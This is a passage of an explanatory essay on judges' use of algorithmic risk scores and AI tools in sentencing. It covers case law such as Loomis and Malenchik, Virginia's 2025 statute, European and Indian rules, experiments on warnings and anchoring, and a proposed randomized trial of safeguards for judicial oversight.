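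Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits and give the judge five warnings. Northpointe has kept the weights secret. The scores identify high-risk groups and cannot single out a high-risk individual. Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk. No one has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and any such tool needs regular checking as populations change. Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. The court wanted the state to update the list as new evidence came in.

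The Harvard Law Review comment *State v. Loomis* (2017) argues that the warnings will probably not work. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about racial bias does not learn how serious those questions are or how much to discount a score of 8. Abrahamson would also have required judges to explain on the record the instrument's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. A defendant could use that explanation on appeal, whereas a standard warning printed in every report does not show how his judge used the score.

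### Indiana's line between length and manner

Six years before *Loomis*, Indiana had set a different limit on how judges may use these tools. Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He scored 41 on the LSI-R, which put him in the high-risk category, and a second questionnaire suggested a drug or alcohol problem. The judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

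In the Indiana Supreme Court's *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), all five justices upheld the sentence. They encouraged judges to use risk scores, and were more enthusiastic about them than the Wisconsin court would be. But they held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and that it should not determine the length of a sentence, though it may help the judge decide how the offender serves it. This limit is consistent with the instrument's purpose: according to the LSI-R's manual, it was "never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

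The distinction between length and manner is clearer than *Loomis*'s "determinative" for some decisions. If Pike's judge in Indiana raised his sentence from 12 months to 18 because he scored 8, she would break the rule. But the court counted suspending all or part of a sentence as a question of manner. She could therefore set 18 months for the burglary and then refuse to suspend any of it, partly because of the score. The score could then account for all the time he spends in prison, even though it did not lengthen his sentence.

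Under the same rule, a low score can support a defendant's request for a suspended sentence, but the judge need not give it any weight. In the companion case *J.S. v. State*, the court found no error when a trial judge disregarded the defendant's score (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2010). Indiana's Court of Appeals was still citing that case in April 2023 (vLex, *J.S. v. State*, 2010).

Malenchik also complained that defence lawyers did not receive the scoring sheets before the hearing. The justices thought it enough that he saw the results in the presentence report and could bring evidence against them. The Kansas Court of Appeals later took a stricter view. John Walls, who had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, got only the cover page of his LSI-R, and officials refused to show him the questions, his answers and the points for each. According to Brookings, the court threw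 out the conditions of his probation because he could not challenge information he had not seen. Loomis, who lost his challenge, had seen his answers but not how they were weighted.

### Considering a score without letting it decide

*Loomis* bars Wisconsin judges from treating a risk score as decisive, but even if every judge obeys, the rule creates what Brookings calls a troubling paradox. If scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to show them to judges. If a score does change a sentence, it was decisive in that case, because the defendant would have received a different sentence without it.

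The rule is hardest on a defendant who appeals. Researchers can show that scores influence sentences by comparing groups, but he has to show what happened in his own case. Let $p_1$ be the share of similar defendants who go to prison when the judge sees a high score, and $p_0$ the share who would go to prison if the judge did not see it. If the high score never keeps anyone out of prison, the chance that a particular prisoner is there because of the score is

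$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

Imprisonment rates differ by six percentage points at Virginia's cut-off. If the rates were 60% and 54% (invented figures), six of every 60 people imprisoned at the higher rate would be there because of the score. Each of the 60 would have a 10% chance of being one of the six, so a court could tell every one of them that the score probably made no difference to him. In Wisconsin, a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. For it to be even more likely than not that the score caused a given defendant's imprisonment, the score would have to more than double the imprisonment rate, and the effects that researchers measured in Virginia and Dane County were far smaller.

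The only remaining evidence is Judge Horne's own statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may well have been right, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. But Horne was describing a hypothetical decision, and a judge influenced by anchoring can still be sincere about his reasons.

The other reasons may also not have been fully independent of the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history. Horne looked at Loomis's history, concluded that he was likely to reoffend, and took the high score as support for this view. Because the score was based on many of the same arrests, it was bound to match his conclusion to some extent. If he treated the score as independent evidence, he counted part of the record twice.

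Defenders of the rule can answer that sentencing has always worked this way. The law requires judges to weigh the gravity of the offence, the character of the offender and the safety of the public, but it has never required them to show that each factor made no difference to the sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pike's judge chooses prison when the considerations against him add up to at least 10. The break-in counts for 5, his record for 4 and the risk score for 2, which makes 11. If the judge left out the score, or either of the other two factors, Pike would get probation. No factor is enough on its own to send him to prison, and nobody would say the judge had let one of them decide.

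On this reading, a score is determinative only if the judge treats it as settling the matter. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack seems to have had something like this in mind when she wrote separately in *Loomis* that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. She took considering to mean weighing the score along with other factors, and relying to mean depending on it. Read this way, the rule forbids a judge to reason that a score of 8 means prison, and requires her to give other grounds, which the defence can dispute.

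This is a good reply to the paradox, but it creates a problem for courts that want to keep using secret formulas. If a score may decide a close case, it will be one of the reasons some people are in prison, so it should be as accurate and open to challenge as the other reasons. Pike can challenge his record by showing that a court dismissed a charge, but he can't challenge the weight an undisclosed formula gives to his age. The court in *Loomis* avoided much of this difficulty by accepting that the score had not affected the sentence. Appeal courts often uphold a decision when a mistake made no difference, but that doesn't show that the score would have been reliable enough to use if it had affected the sentence.

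An appeal court can also overturn a sentence without proof of exactly how the disputed material affected it, as Arizona's did in the Pelkey case. If a court treated an untested score like the AI video in that case, Loomis would not have had to prove what Horne would have done without the score. But the video was an extreme case, and the court objected to its invented statements, whereas a score is a statistical estimate.

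### Virginia's 2025 statute

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), § 19.2-11.14, covers decisions from pretrial detention to parole, including sentencing. The judge, or whoever else the law puts in charge of the decision, must make it, and no such decision may be made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Any use of a tool's recommendation or prediction is open to any challenge the law permits.

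The text changed a great deal on the way. In the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), the version its sponsors introduced in January, a qualified person had to review and approve a tool's output before anyone used it. Plural's *HB 1642* (2025) gives the dates of the later versions:

| Version | Limit on how a decision is made | What the defence may challenge | What the human must record |
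|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, January 2025 | A qualified person approves the output before use. No decision rests solely on it without documented oversight | Not mentioned | The output, and the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it |
| House version, January | The output is not the sole basis, and a human makes the final decision | Not mentioned | Nothing |
| Passed by both chambers, February | The judge decides, and never solely on the basis of the output | Use of the tool, recommendation or prediction | Nothing |
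| Enacted, April | The judge decides, with the involvement of a human decision-maker | Use of the recommendation or prediction | Nothing |

Governor Glenn Youngkin proposed the final changes, and both chambers accepted them on 2 April with no votes against. The law took effect on 1 July 2025. A court reporters' association had approached the governor's office about the bill, and its JCR article *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) describes the law as requiring human oversight. The bill's first version used and defined the word "oversight", but the enacted text uses "involvement" and doesn't define it.

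The difference matters for a judge who accepts every recommendation without thinking. Under the February wording, she would arguably have broken the law, because she decided solely on the basis of the tool's output. Under the enacted wording, she seems to comply, because a human decision-maker was involved. The requirement adds little to the sentence before it, since a judge who makes a decision is always involved in it. The loss is small, because a judge could also have satisfied the "solely" test by mentioning one other factor, but the February wording at least gave a defendant something to argue about.

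The right to challenge is also limited to challenges "permitted by law", so a defendant must find a basis for the challenge in some other law. The statute doesn't entitle him to see the score, the answers behind it or the formula. Youngkin's amendment also removed the reference to challenging the use of the tool itself, as the Virginia Division of Legislative Services noted in its summary. A lawyer can presumably still argue that a court should not use a prediction because the tool is unreliable, but the text no longer explicitly supports that argument.

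It is also unclear which software the statute covers. The definition includes any "machine-based system or algorithm" that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. This seems broad enough to cover a program that proposes an 18-month sentence, and perhaps the points tables on Virginia's own worksheets. A program that only summarises a file makes no prediction and, on its face, no recommendation, so the statute may not cover it. If it doesn't, Pike could invoke the statute against his score but not against the summary that left out his employer's letter.

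Pike's judge would have complied with the enacted law. Under the bill as introduced, she would also have had to write down that the tool recommended prison and why she agreed. That duty would have taken time in thousands of routine cases, and judges might have written stock phrases to satisfy it. But it would have put the recommendation in the record, where an appeal court could see it.

### SCHUFA and automated decisions in Europe

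One test in European law depends on how heavily people rely on a score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and described its method in general terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It argued that it had made no decision, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

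Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the protection, because the company that produced the score could explain it but would not have to, while the lender that made the decision usually could not explain the score.

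An earlier calculation can therefore count as the decision even when a human acts last. Virginia's statute attaches no consequences to how heavily the human relied on the tool. The European test also makes proof easier. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost every case where the score is too low. The applicant could rely on this general practice and did not have to prove that the lender would have approved the loan without the score.

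In February 2025, the Court of Justice addressed secrecy in a second ruling. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Unlike Northpointe in *Loomis*, a company that claims this would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

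Neither ruling governs a criminal sentence. The GDPR does not apply when the responsible authorities process personal data to prosecute crimes or carry out criminal penalties. The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers that work, and each member state has to write it into national law. Its Article 11 also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on the person or seriously affect them. National law may authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. Data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a defendant would normally have to raise the point within the criminal case.

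The two laws use similar words, so a lawyer could argue that the reasoning in SCHUFA should also apply to risk scores in criminal courts. That argument would be hard to win for most of the instruments studied so far. Banks refused nearly everyone with a low score, while Virginia's judges followed the recommendation to divert in fewer than half of the cases, so a court could reasonably find that the judges did not draw strongly on it. The SCHUFA test would cover a tool that judges almost always follow, but perhaps not one that changes the result for six people in a hundred.

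### The AI Act's rules for courts

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tools themselves. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Systems for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from published judgments, fall outside this category. The preamble adds that AI tools may support a judge but must not replace her, and that a human must make the final decision.

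Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that a human can oversee it. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. These duties address the judge's practical ability to override a tool, which Virginia's statute does not. A person harmed by a decision will also be able to ask for a clear explanation of the part the system played in it. Asking what part a score played is more practical than asking whether it was determinative, because a court can explain the role it gave the score without claiming to know what it would have decided without it.

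The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for the high-risk rules, but in May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone them, until 2 December 2027 for court tools. A relevant ban has been in force since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. An instrument that a judge uses alongside the conviction and criminal record may therefore fall outside the ban, though a score built mainly from age and employment would be harder to defend.

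Some of the tools discussed here may fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, so a fixed points table that only adds numbers may not qualify, even though it can influence a sentence as much as a more elaborate model. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people. This exemption doesn't cover AI risk scores, which are a form of profiling, but the maker of a program that condenses case files might try to claim it.

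### India's draft rules

India may go further and ban AI risk scores from its courts, but the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), published on 3 June, are only a draft. The court extended the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July in its notice *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026). Chief Justice Surya Kant still called them draft regulations on 1 October, according to ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). Even after adoption, the regulations would take effect in each High Court's territory only on a date chosen by that court's chief justice.

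The draft makes AI "strictly subservient" to human judgment and treats its output as advice. Judges and staff must take reasonable care to verify the output before using it, and may not excuse a plainly wrong decision by pointing to an opaque system or an invented citation. Under a wide exception, however, the officer responsible may skip verification if he records his reasons in writing. Systems that nobody can explain would face closer scrutiny and restrictions where a person's liberty is at stake.

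According to Mondaq's *Human Primacy In The Age Of Algorithms*, Regulation 20 bars courts from using risk scores to predict reoffending, flight or conduct on bail, and forbids AI to sentence anyone without human oversight. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) describes a stricter rule that forbids any use of AI to reach a sentence, but the passage it quotes prohibits only outcomes reached through algorithmic decision-making "alone" or solely on the basis of AI-generated material. The passage also requires the human judge to be the "determinative authority", and "determinative" is the word that caused trouble in *Loomis*.

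The draft's definition of algorithmic decision-making includes decisions that an algorithm's output merely informs, so it is hard to tell when an outcome results from such decision-making alone. The ban on risk scores is clearer, because a court would not have to measure how much a score contributed to the outcome. But the ban covers only scoring by an AI system, which the draft defines as one that "infers, learns, and generates" its output. A points table like the PSA might therefore be lawful, while a machine-learning model that gave the same person the same score would not be.

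In April 2026 the Gujarat High Court in India adopted a stricter policy. It barred judges in its own and lower courts from using AI for bail or sentencing considerations, for weighing evidence or for drafting judgments, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC bars AI use for adjudication, verdicts*. They may still use it to find precedents, and to improve the language of a draft if the legal reasoning is their own. Under this policy Pike's judge could not have used an AI risk score. She could have used AI to improve the language of her reasons, but only she would know whether it had also changed their substance.

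## Safeguards meant to keep the judgment independent

Courts and legislators have tried to protect a judge's own reasoning with warnings, explanations, training, and requirements that create a record others can check. Most experiments on these safeguards tested laypeople, who estimated risks or judged guilt but did not choose a sentence.

### Written warnings

The *Loomis* warnings are meant to stop judges from giving a score more weight than it deserves. The Harvard comment *State v. Loomis* predicted that the warnings would fail. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested them in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They recruited 878 American laypeople with jury experience and used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. In the main version, participants first decided on bail without seeing the machine's prediction.

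Max Planck Law's summary of the study, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, reports that the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and how confident they felt, but not their bail decisions. This may be because bail is a yes-or-no choice. Someone who would jail anyone above a 50% risk makes the same decision when a warning lowers her estimate from 60% to 55%. Participants also got no better at identifying the people who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plain language and adding that the predictions were often wrong made little difference.

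When participants were given stronger measures, including feedback, payment for correct answers and strong graphic warnings, they followed the algorithm less often. However, they departed from its advice more when it was closer to the truth. A court that judged the warnings only by how often people departed from the score would have mistaken this for a success.

Warnings worked better in a simulated medical task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments in which people classified images of invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. People who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than people who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the last experiment, people who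 had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

The two tasks differ because a participant who looked carefully at a tissue sample could see that the AI had made a mistake, whereas nobody can look at a defendant and see whether he will reoffend. A warning may therefore be most useful when it directs the judge to something she can verify. For example, "This score counts a 2021 burglary conviction; check it against the court record" could have exposed the error in Pike's score, but a statement that studies have raised questions about the instrument could not have.

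### How laypeople use a score

A judge's power to override a tool is useful only if the judge can tell when the tool is wrong. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested this on 554 online workers in the United States. Each worker estimated how likely 25 real defendants were to miss court or be arrested if released. Some also saw estimates from a risk model that the researchers had built to resemble those in use.

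The score made participants more accurate, but they could not tell how accurate it was on the cases in front of them. More confident participants did slightly worse than less confident ones. But participants could generally tell how strongly the score had influenced them. This lends a little support to judges like Horne, who said that COMPAS had not changed the sentence he imposed. However, a pattern across hundreds of people does not make one person's account of one decision reliable.

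Green and Chen measured influence with a formula that also works for sentences:

$$I=\frac{t-c}{r-c}$$

Here $c$ is the average estimate for a defendant without the score, $t$ is the average with it, and $r$ is the score itself. If the average estimate is 30% without the score and 42% with it, and the score is 50%, then $I$ is 12/20, or 0.6. A value of 0 means that people ignored the score and 1 means that they adopted it. The average in the experiment was 0.61.

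The model's influence also depended on the defendant's race. When the model's estimate was higher than participants' own, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants also raised their estimates above the model's more often for black defendants, partly because they reacted to previous convictions, which the model had already counted and which were more common among the black defendants. A safeguard that encourages people to adjust a score could make this double counting worse.

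### Explanations and training

An explanation of the score ought to prevent double counting by showing what the score already includes. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, another 2019 study, tried this along with several other designs. Their 1,156 participants in the bail task were again laypeople, and the researchers assigned them at random to six versions:

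| What participants saw | What it resembles in court |
|---|---|
| No score | A judge without a tool |
| The score | The usual printout |
| The score, already filled in as the answer | A rule that judges must justify overrides |
| The score, after giving their own answer | A provisional judgment |
| The score and the facts that raised or lowered it | An explanation |
| The score and, after each answer, what the defendant really did | Training through feedback |

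Every version except the one with feedback produced better predictions than having no score. But in every version, including the one with an explanation meant to address the problem, participants did not rely more on the model when it was more accurate, and racial bias in how they used the score persisted.

Other research on explanations is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations reduced reliance on bad advice and others in which explanations increased it. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together.

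Pike's case suggests one reason. An explanation that "a previous burglary conviction raised this score" would accurately describe the calculation and make the score of 8 look more convincing, but the judge also needs to know whether the conviction exists. The Default Assistant's links to the original pages are more useful here because they let a reader check the input.

More surprisingly, giving people feedback on the outcome of each case seems to have wiped out the benefit of the score, since they did no better than people without one. Single outcomes may have misled them. Even if a 30% estimate is exactly right, three out of ten people with that estimate will get into trouble, and each of them makes the estimate look too low. Judges would learn even less from experience, because they hear about only some of their failures, months later, and usually hear nothing about their successes.

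Despite these results, some training may be useful. In the JudgeGPT trial, a targeted course changed what working judges asked the program to do. It is also easier to teach people which tasks to give a program, or where to look for errors, than to teach them to sense when a forecast is wrong.

### A provisional judgment before the advice

In Green and Chen's comparison, people who answered before they saw the score made the best predictions, both in the bail task and in a similar one about loans. Answering first should weaken anchoring, because people base their first estimate on the case file. But these participants also considered each case twice, and no group did that without seeing a score, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

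Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, examined what happens when the advice is wrong. Their first experiment had 150 laypeople in Spain read witness statements and rate a defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. An invented AI system gave its own rating, which matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Some participants gave their own rating before seeing the AI's, and others gave it afterwards:

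| | Own rating first | AI rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating correct when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own rating correct in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The first row is good evidence that wrong advice damages later judgments. The second shows that judging the case beforehand gives little protection once the advice appears, because the remaining gap was too small to be statistically significant. Of the 74 people who had rated the case first, only ten adopted the AI's wrong answer. Another 32 must have settled on "medium", the only other wrong option. So the advice mostly made them less sure of what they had read, which a simple count of agreement would not show.

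The third row is evidence against judging first, since correct advice helped the people who saw it early. In a second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine cases and clearer evidence, this advantage disappeared but the harm from wrong advice remained. Where the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged first rated guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, against 28 for people who had already seen the AI's wrong rating. But once both groups had seen that rating, only about 30% of each got all three of the misleading cases right.

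A judge may be less easily swayed than an online volunteer, because she has experience and has to defend her decision. But Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work by Green and Chen suggesting that laypeople and professionals behave alike in such tasks, and the German lawyers who threw loaded dice were swayed by the result despite their experience. Neither finding shows how a judge in a real case would respond to advice after she had committed to a sentence.

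Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, also had laypeople answer first, and Agudo and colleagues suspect that this is why participants so rarely changed their predictions. A court where judges rarely changed their predictions could still be worse off if the few changes were mistakes or if the judges were keeping bad first guesses.

Agudo and colleagues would let the human decide and use the AI only as a second opinion to flag possible mistakes, with another person settling any disagreement. For example, a judge might write "probation", learn that the program recommends 18 months in prison, and pass the file to a colleague. This would take a lot of judges' time if disagreements were common. The colleague would also need to read the file before learning which sentence came from the judge and which from the program.

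Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help. In their large experiment, this improved people's decisions more than constant advice did. Courts should be cautious about using this approach, because judges may read meaning into the absence of advice, as they seem to have done with Virginia's blank boxes.

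### Records that other people can check

Recording a provisional sentence before seeing the tool's recommendation makes any later change visible, even if it doesn't protect the judge from bad advice. If she writes down 12 months, sees a recommendation of 18 and then imposes 17, the record shows that she changed her mind, and she can be asked to explain the extra five months. Without the first number, an appeal court would see only a lawful sentence with sensible reasons.

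Many rules require an explanation only when a judge departs from the advice, which makes agreeing easier, particularly on a busy day. Similarly, officials in Catalonia's prison service need a second person's approval to change a rating from RisCanvi, the tool they use to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagreed with the tool in only 3.2% of cases, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rated high risk went on to reoffend. That disagreement rate is far below the override rates of American judges, though it does not measure the tool's influence.

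Virginia's original bill would have corrected the imbalance by requiring judges to give reasons for agreement too, but they could have used stock phrases or had a program write the reasons. Boilerplate would be harder to use if judges had to say which entry in the score they checked and against which document. To do this, Pike's judge would have had to open the record of the 2021 charge.

Disclosure to the defence lets someone with both the knowledge and the motive to find errors look for them. Pike knows that the court dismissed the charge, but to catch the error he has to see the points for each answer, the source of each entry, and any summary the judge read. He needs these before the hearing, and a lawyer with time to go through them. The lawyers in the Mississippi case could spot the errors because they had the whole order. Disclosure works less well for a formula's weights, which a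 defendant can dispute only with an expert's help, and it will not reveal whether the judge gave the case much thought.

An audit can check how judges use a tool's recommendations if the court logs each recommendation, when the judge opened it, what she had provisionally decided, the final sentence and any later correction. An auditor could then find a judge who accepts every recommendation within seconds, or one who ignores lenient advice mainly for black defendants, as judges did in Kentucky. But a judge who knows about the log may leave the recommendation open for five minutes without reading it. Even with an accurate log, an auditor can measure only how often the judge agreed with the tool, not how much it influenced her.

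### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can effectively oversee an algorithm's decisions. He argues that the evidence suggests they can't, and that promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools because the oversight seems to answer every complaint about them.

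In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a tool whose workings the sentencing judge could not see, partly because he was free to disregard its score.

Green also argues that oversight policies let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. If Pike's false conviction came to light, his judge would be blamed for relying on it, although somebody else bought the program, set the cut-off and left the calculation out of the report. Agudo and colleagues similarly describe people crediting the algorithm when a system works and blaming the human when it fails. Time pressure adds to the problem. Green, quoted in Hindi (2025, *Green*), says that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

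Judges often override the tools, as they did in Wisconsin and Virginia, so they don't simply obey them. But Green's argument is about whether people catch the tool's errors, and the results from the mid-Atlantic city show that frequent overrides don't prove they do. In 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still found little evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

The quality of oversight depends on its design. The Default Assistant's users, who had a checklist and links to the evidence, caught most of its mistakes. Green accepts that better-designed oversight may help. But before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require the agency to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval.

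Most defenders of human oversight could accept the demand for evidence that it works. The remaining disagreement is about what a court should do without that evidence. Green argues that it should not use the tool. This is persuasive for a secret tool that predicts poorly, but less so for a points table whose errors the defence can find, since a judge deciding without the table will also make mistakes. In either case, a written assurance that the judge has the last word does not show that the oversight works.

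### A trial that a court system could run

To find out, a court could vary at random what its judges see, which Ben-Michael and colleagues point out is feasible even where the law requires a human to make the final decision. A court system could assign sentencing cases to four groups:

| Group | Provisional sentence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Never shown |
| 2 | No | Shown from the start |
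| 3 | Yes | Shown after the provisional sentence |
| 4 | Yes | Not shown; the judge simply reconsiders |

Comparing groups 1 and 2 shows how much the tool influences sentences in ordinary use. Comparing groups 2 and 3 tests whether it helps for judges to commit to a sentence before seeing the advice. Group 4 shows how much sentences change when judges reconsider without the advice. If sentences rise by two months in group 3 after judges see the advice, and by half a month in group 4 without it, the advice accounts for about a month and a half of the increase in group 3.

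Recording the provisional sentence also makes the trial more precise. Suppose each group has 400 cases and the standard deviation of sentences is ten months. The difference between two group averages then has a standard error of

$$10\sqrt{\frac{2}{400}}\approx0.7\text{ months}$$

so the trial could easily miss an effect of one month. Changes from provisional to final sentence would vary much less. If their standard deviation is three months, the standard error falls to about 0.2, and an effect of one month would stand out.

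Whether judges follow good advice and resist bad advice is harder to test, because no outcome proves a sentence right. The trial therefore needs a narrower definition of bad advice. One option is to call advice wrong if it depends on a factual error, such as a dismissed charge that a program counted as a conviction. A panel of judges who have read the full file but not the recommendation can supply a benchmark sentence.

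Courts should test this on closed files, because they can plant errors there without harming anyone. Suppose the panel would give a burglar 12 months, and the judges in the trial provisionally say 15. The tool recommends 12 months if its record is correct and 18 if it counts the dismissed charge. The judges try three versions, and the last column assumes that the tool is wrong in 10% of cases (all numbers are invented):

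| Version | Final sentence after right advice | Final sentence after wrong advice | Average distance from the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 13 months | 17 months | 1.4 months |
| With a general warning | 14 months | 16 months | 2.2 months |
| With links to the court records | 13 months | 15.5 months | 1.25 months |

When judges see only the recommendation, Green and Chen's formula gives an influence of two-thirds whether the advice is right, (13 − 15)/(12 − 15), or wrong, (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), so the judges follow wrong advice as readily as right advice. Their average error is still smaller than the three months by which they missed the panel's sentence on their own, but one burglar in ten gets a sentence five months longer than the panel's.

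The general warning halves the influence of both right and wrong advice. This makes sentences worse on average because the tool is usually right, even though judges appear more independent. The links leave the influence of right advice at two-thirds and reduce that of wrong advice to one-sixth. A safeguard should be judged by the difference between these two influences, which an audit that counted only overrides could not measure.

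A trial on live cases would have to last long enough for judges to get used to the tool, and some might learn to guess the score, as the Wisconsin commissioner did. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers how to define and measure effects in this situation. Assigning the tool to whole courtrooms instead of single cases would reduce such guessing but require many more judges.

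### Experimenting with real sentences

A trial that assigned the tool at random would give some people longer sentences by chance. The best defence is that chance already affects sentences, and nobody learns from it. Whether Pike's report includes a score depends on the county where police arrested him, and Virginia moved its cut-off by three points overnight. When nobody knows whether a tool improves sentences, assigning it at random is fairer than using it for everyone on a hunch.

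This defence has limits. A court may not withhold information the law requires the judge to consider, and it should not show one group a tool that the court already has good reason to think harmful. It must not plant a false conviction in a live case, or leave a real one in place to see whether the judge notices. If staff find an error, they have to correct it at once, even though this spoils the data, and an error found after sentencing should reopen the case. An independent board should be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse.

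Varying only when judges see the recommendation avoids some of these objections, because every judge still sees it before imposing the sentence. A judge could hear both lawyers on the offence and the offender, write down a provisional sentence, open the recommendation, and then hear the lawyers on that too. Writing the provisional sentence before any argument would be quicker, but it would encourage her to make up her mind before hearing Pike's lawyer.

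The defence's right to see the material complicates the measurements. The Wisconsin analysis assumed that the printout could affect a defendant's later behaviour only through the judge's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption fails if the judge tells the defendant about the recommendation and he behaves differently as a result. A trial that measures only sentences does not need the assumption, but its estimate will include the effect of the lawyers' arguments about the recommendation, which a court cannot prohibit for the sake of the study.

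The last problem is whether to disclose the provisional sentence. If Pike learned that his judge had written "probation" before she saw the 18 months, he would have a strong argument on appeal. Judges who foresaw this might write something vague or severe, which would make the record useless. Keeping the provisional sentence secret would protect the data but hide from Pike the best evidence of what changed his sentence, which is hard to reconcile with *Gardner*. A court could try the procedure on closed files first. Before using it in live cases, the court would have to decide whether the defence may see the provisional sentence, and tell judges and defendants what it had decided.

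## Which automated stages people regard as fair

A court could run such a trial, keep careful records and still lose public confidence if people come to believe that a machine is sentencing defendants. Barysė and Sarel designed their survey to test whether people's reaction depends on which part of the judge's work the software does.

### The Lithuanian survey

The researchers ran the survey online in Lithuania in May and June 2021. Lithuanian courts already had an electronic services portal and recorded their hearings, but judges did not use AI directly. The researchers posted invitations on a legal news site and in Facebook groups, emailed university scholars, and asked lawyers and judges to pass the invitation on. They reached older people through a university for pensioners. The article gives the sample as 296 people in its introduction and 269 elsewhere. The tables match 269, so 296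 is probably a mistake.

For each stage in turn, respondents chose one of five levels of automation. According to the main text, they had to pick the option that "would best ensure the fairest verdict in most cases", but in the translated questionnaire in the appendix, it is the option that would "best provide a final solution in most cases". If the appendix is closer to the original Lithuanian, some respondents may have chosen what they thought would work well rather than what they thought was fair.

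The table shortens the wording of the options and gives the share of the 269 respondents who chose each:

| Level | Gathering information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Judge searches alone: 10% | Judge does all the analysis: 14% | Judge alone rates the options: 16% | Only the judge writes the ruling: 18% |
| Low | Program searches by keyword, judge selects what is relevant: 20% | Program analyses, judge interprets: 49% | Program and judge both rate the options: 49% | Program drafts ruling and reasons, judge accepts, edits or replaces them: 46% |
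| Intermediate | Program also highlights what seems most relevant, judge selects: 39% | Program also interprets, judge adjusts if necessary: 19% | Program rates the options and explains, judge steps in if necessary: 21% | Program drafts, judge has limited time to reject: 17% |
| High | Program chooses the keywords and selects what is relevant: 27% | Judge can only read the result: 16% | Judge sees a shortlist without explanations: 13% | Judge may edit only in exceptional cases: 17% |
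| Full | Judge sees no results: 2% | Judge sees nothing: 1% | Judge sees nothing: 1% | Judge cannot change the ruling: 2% |

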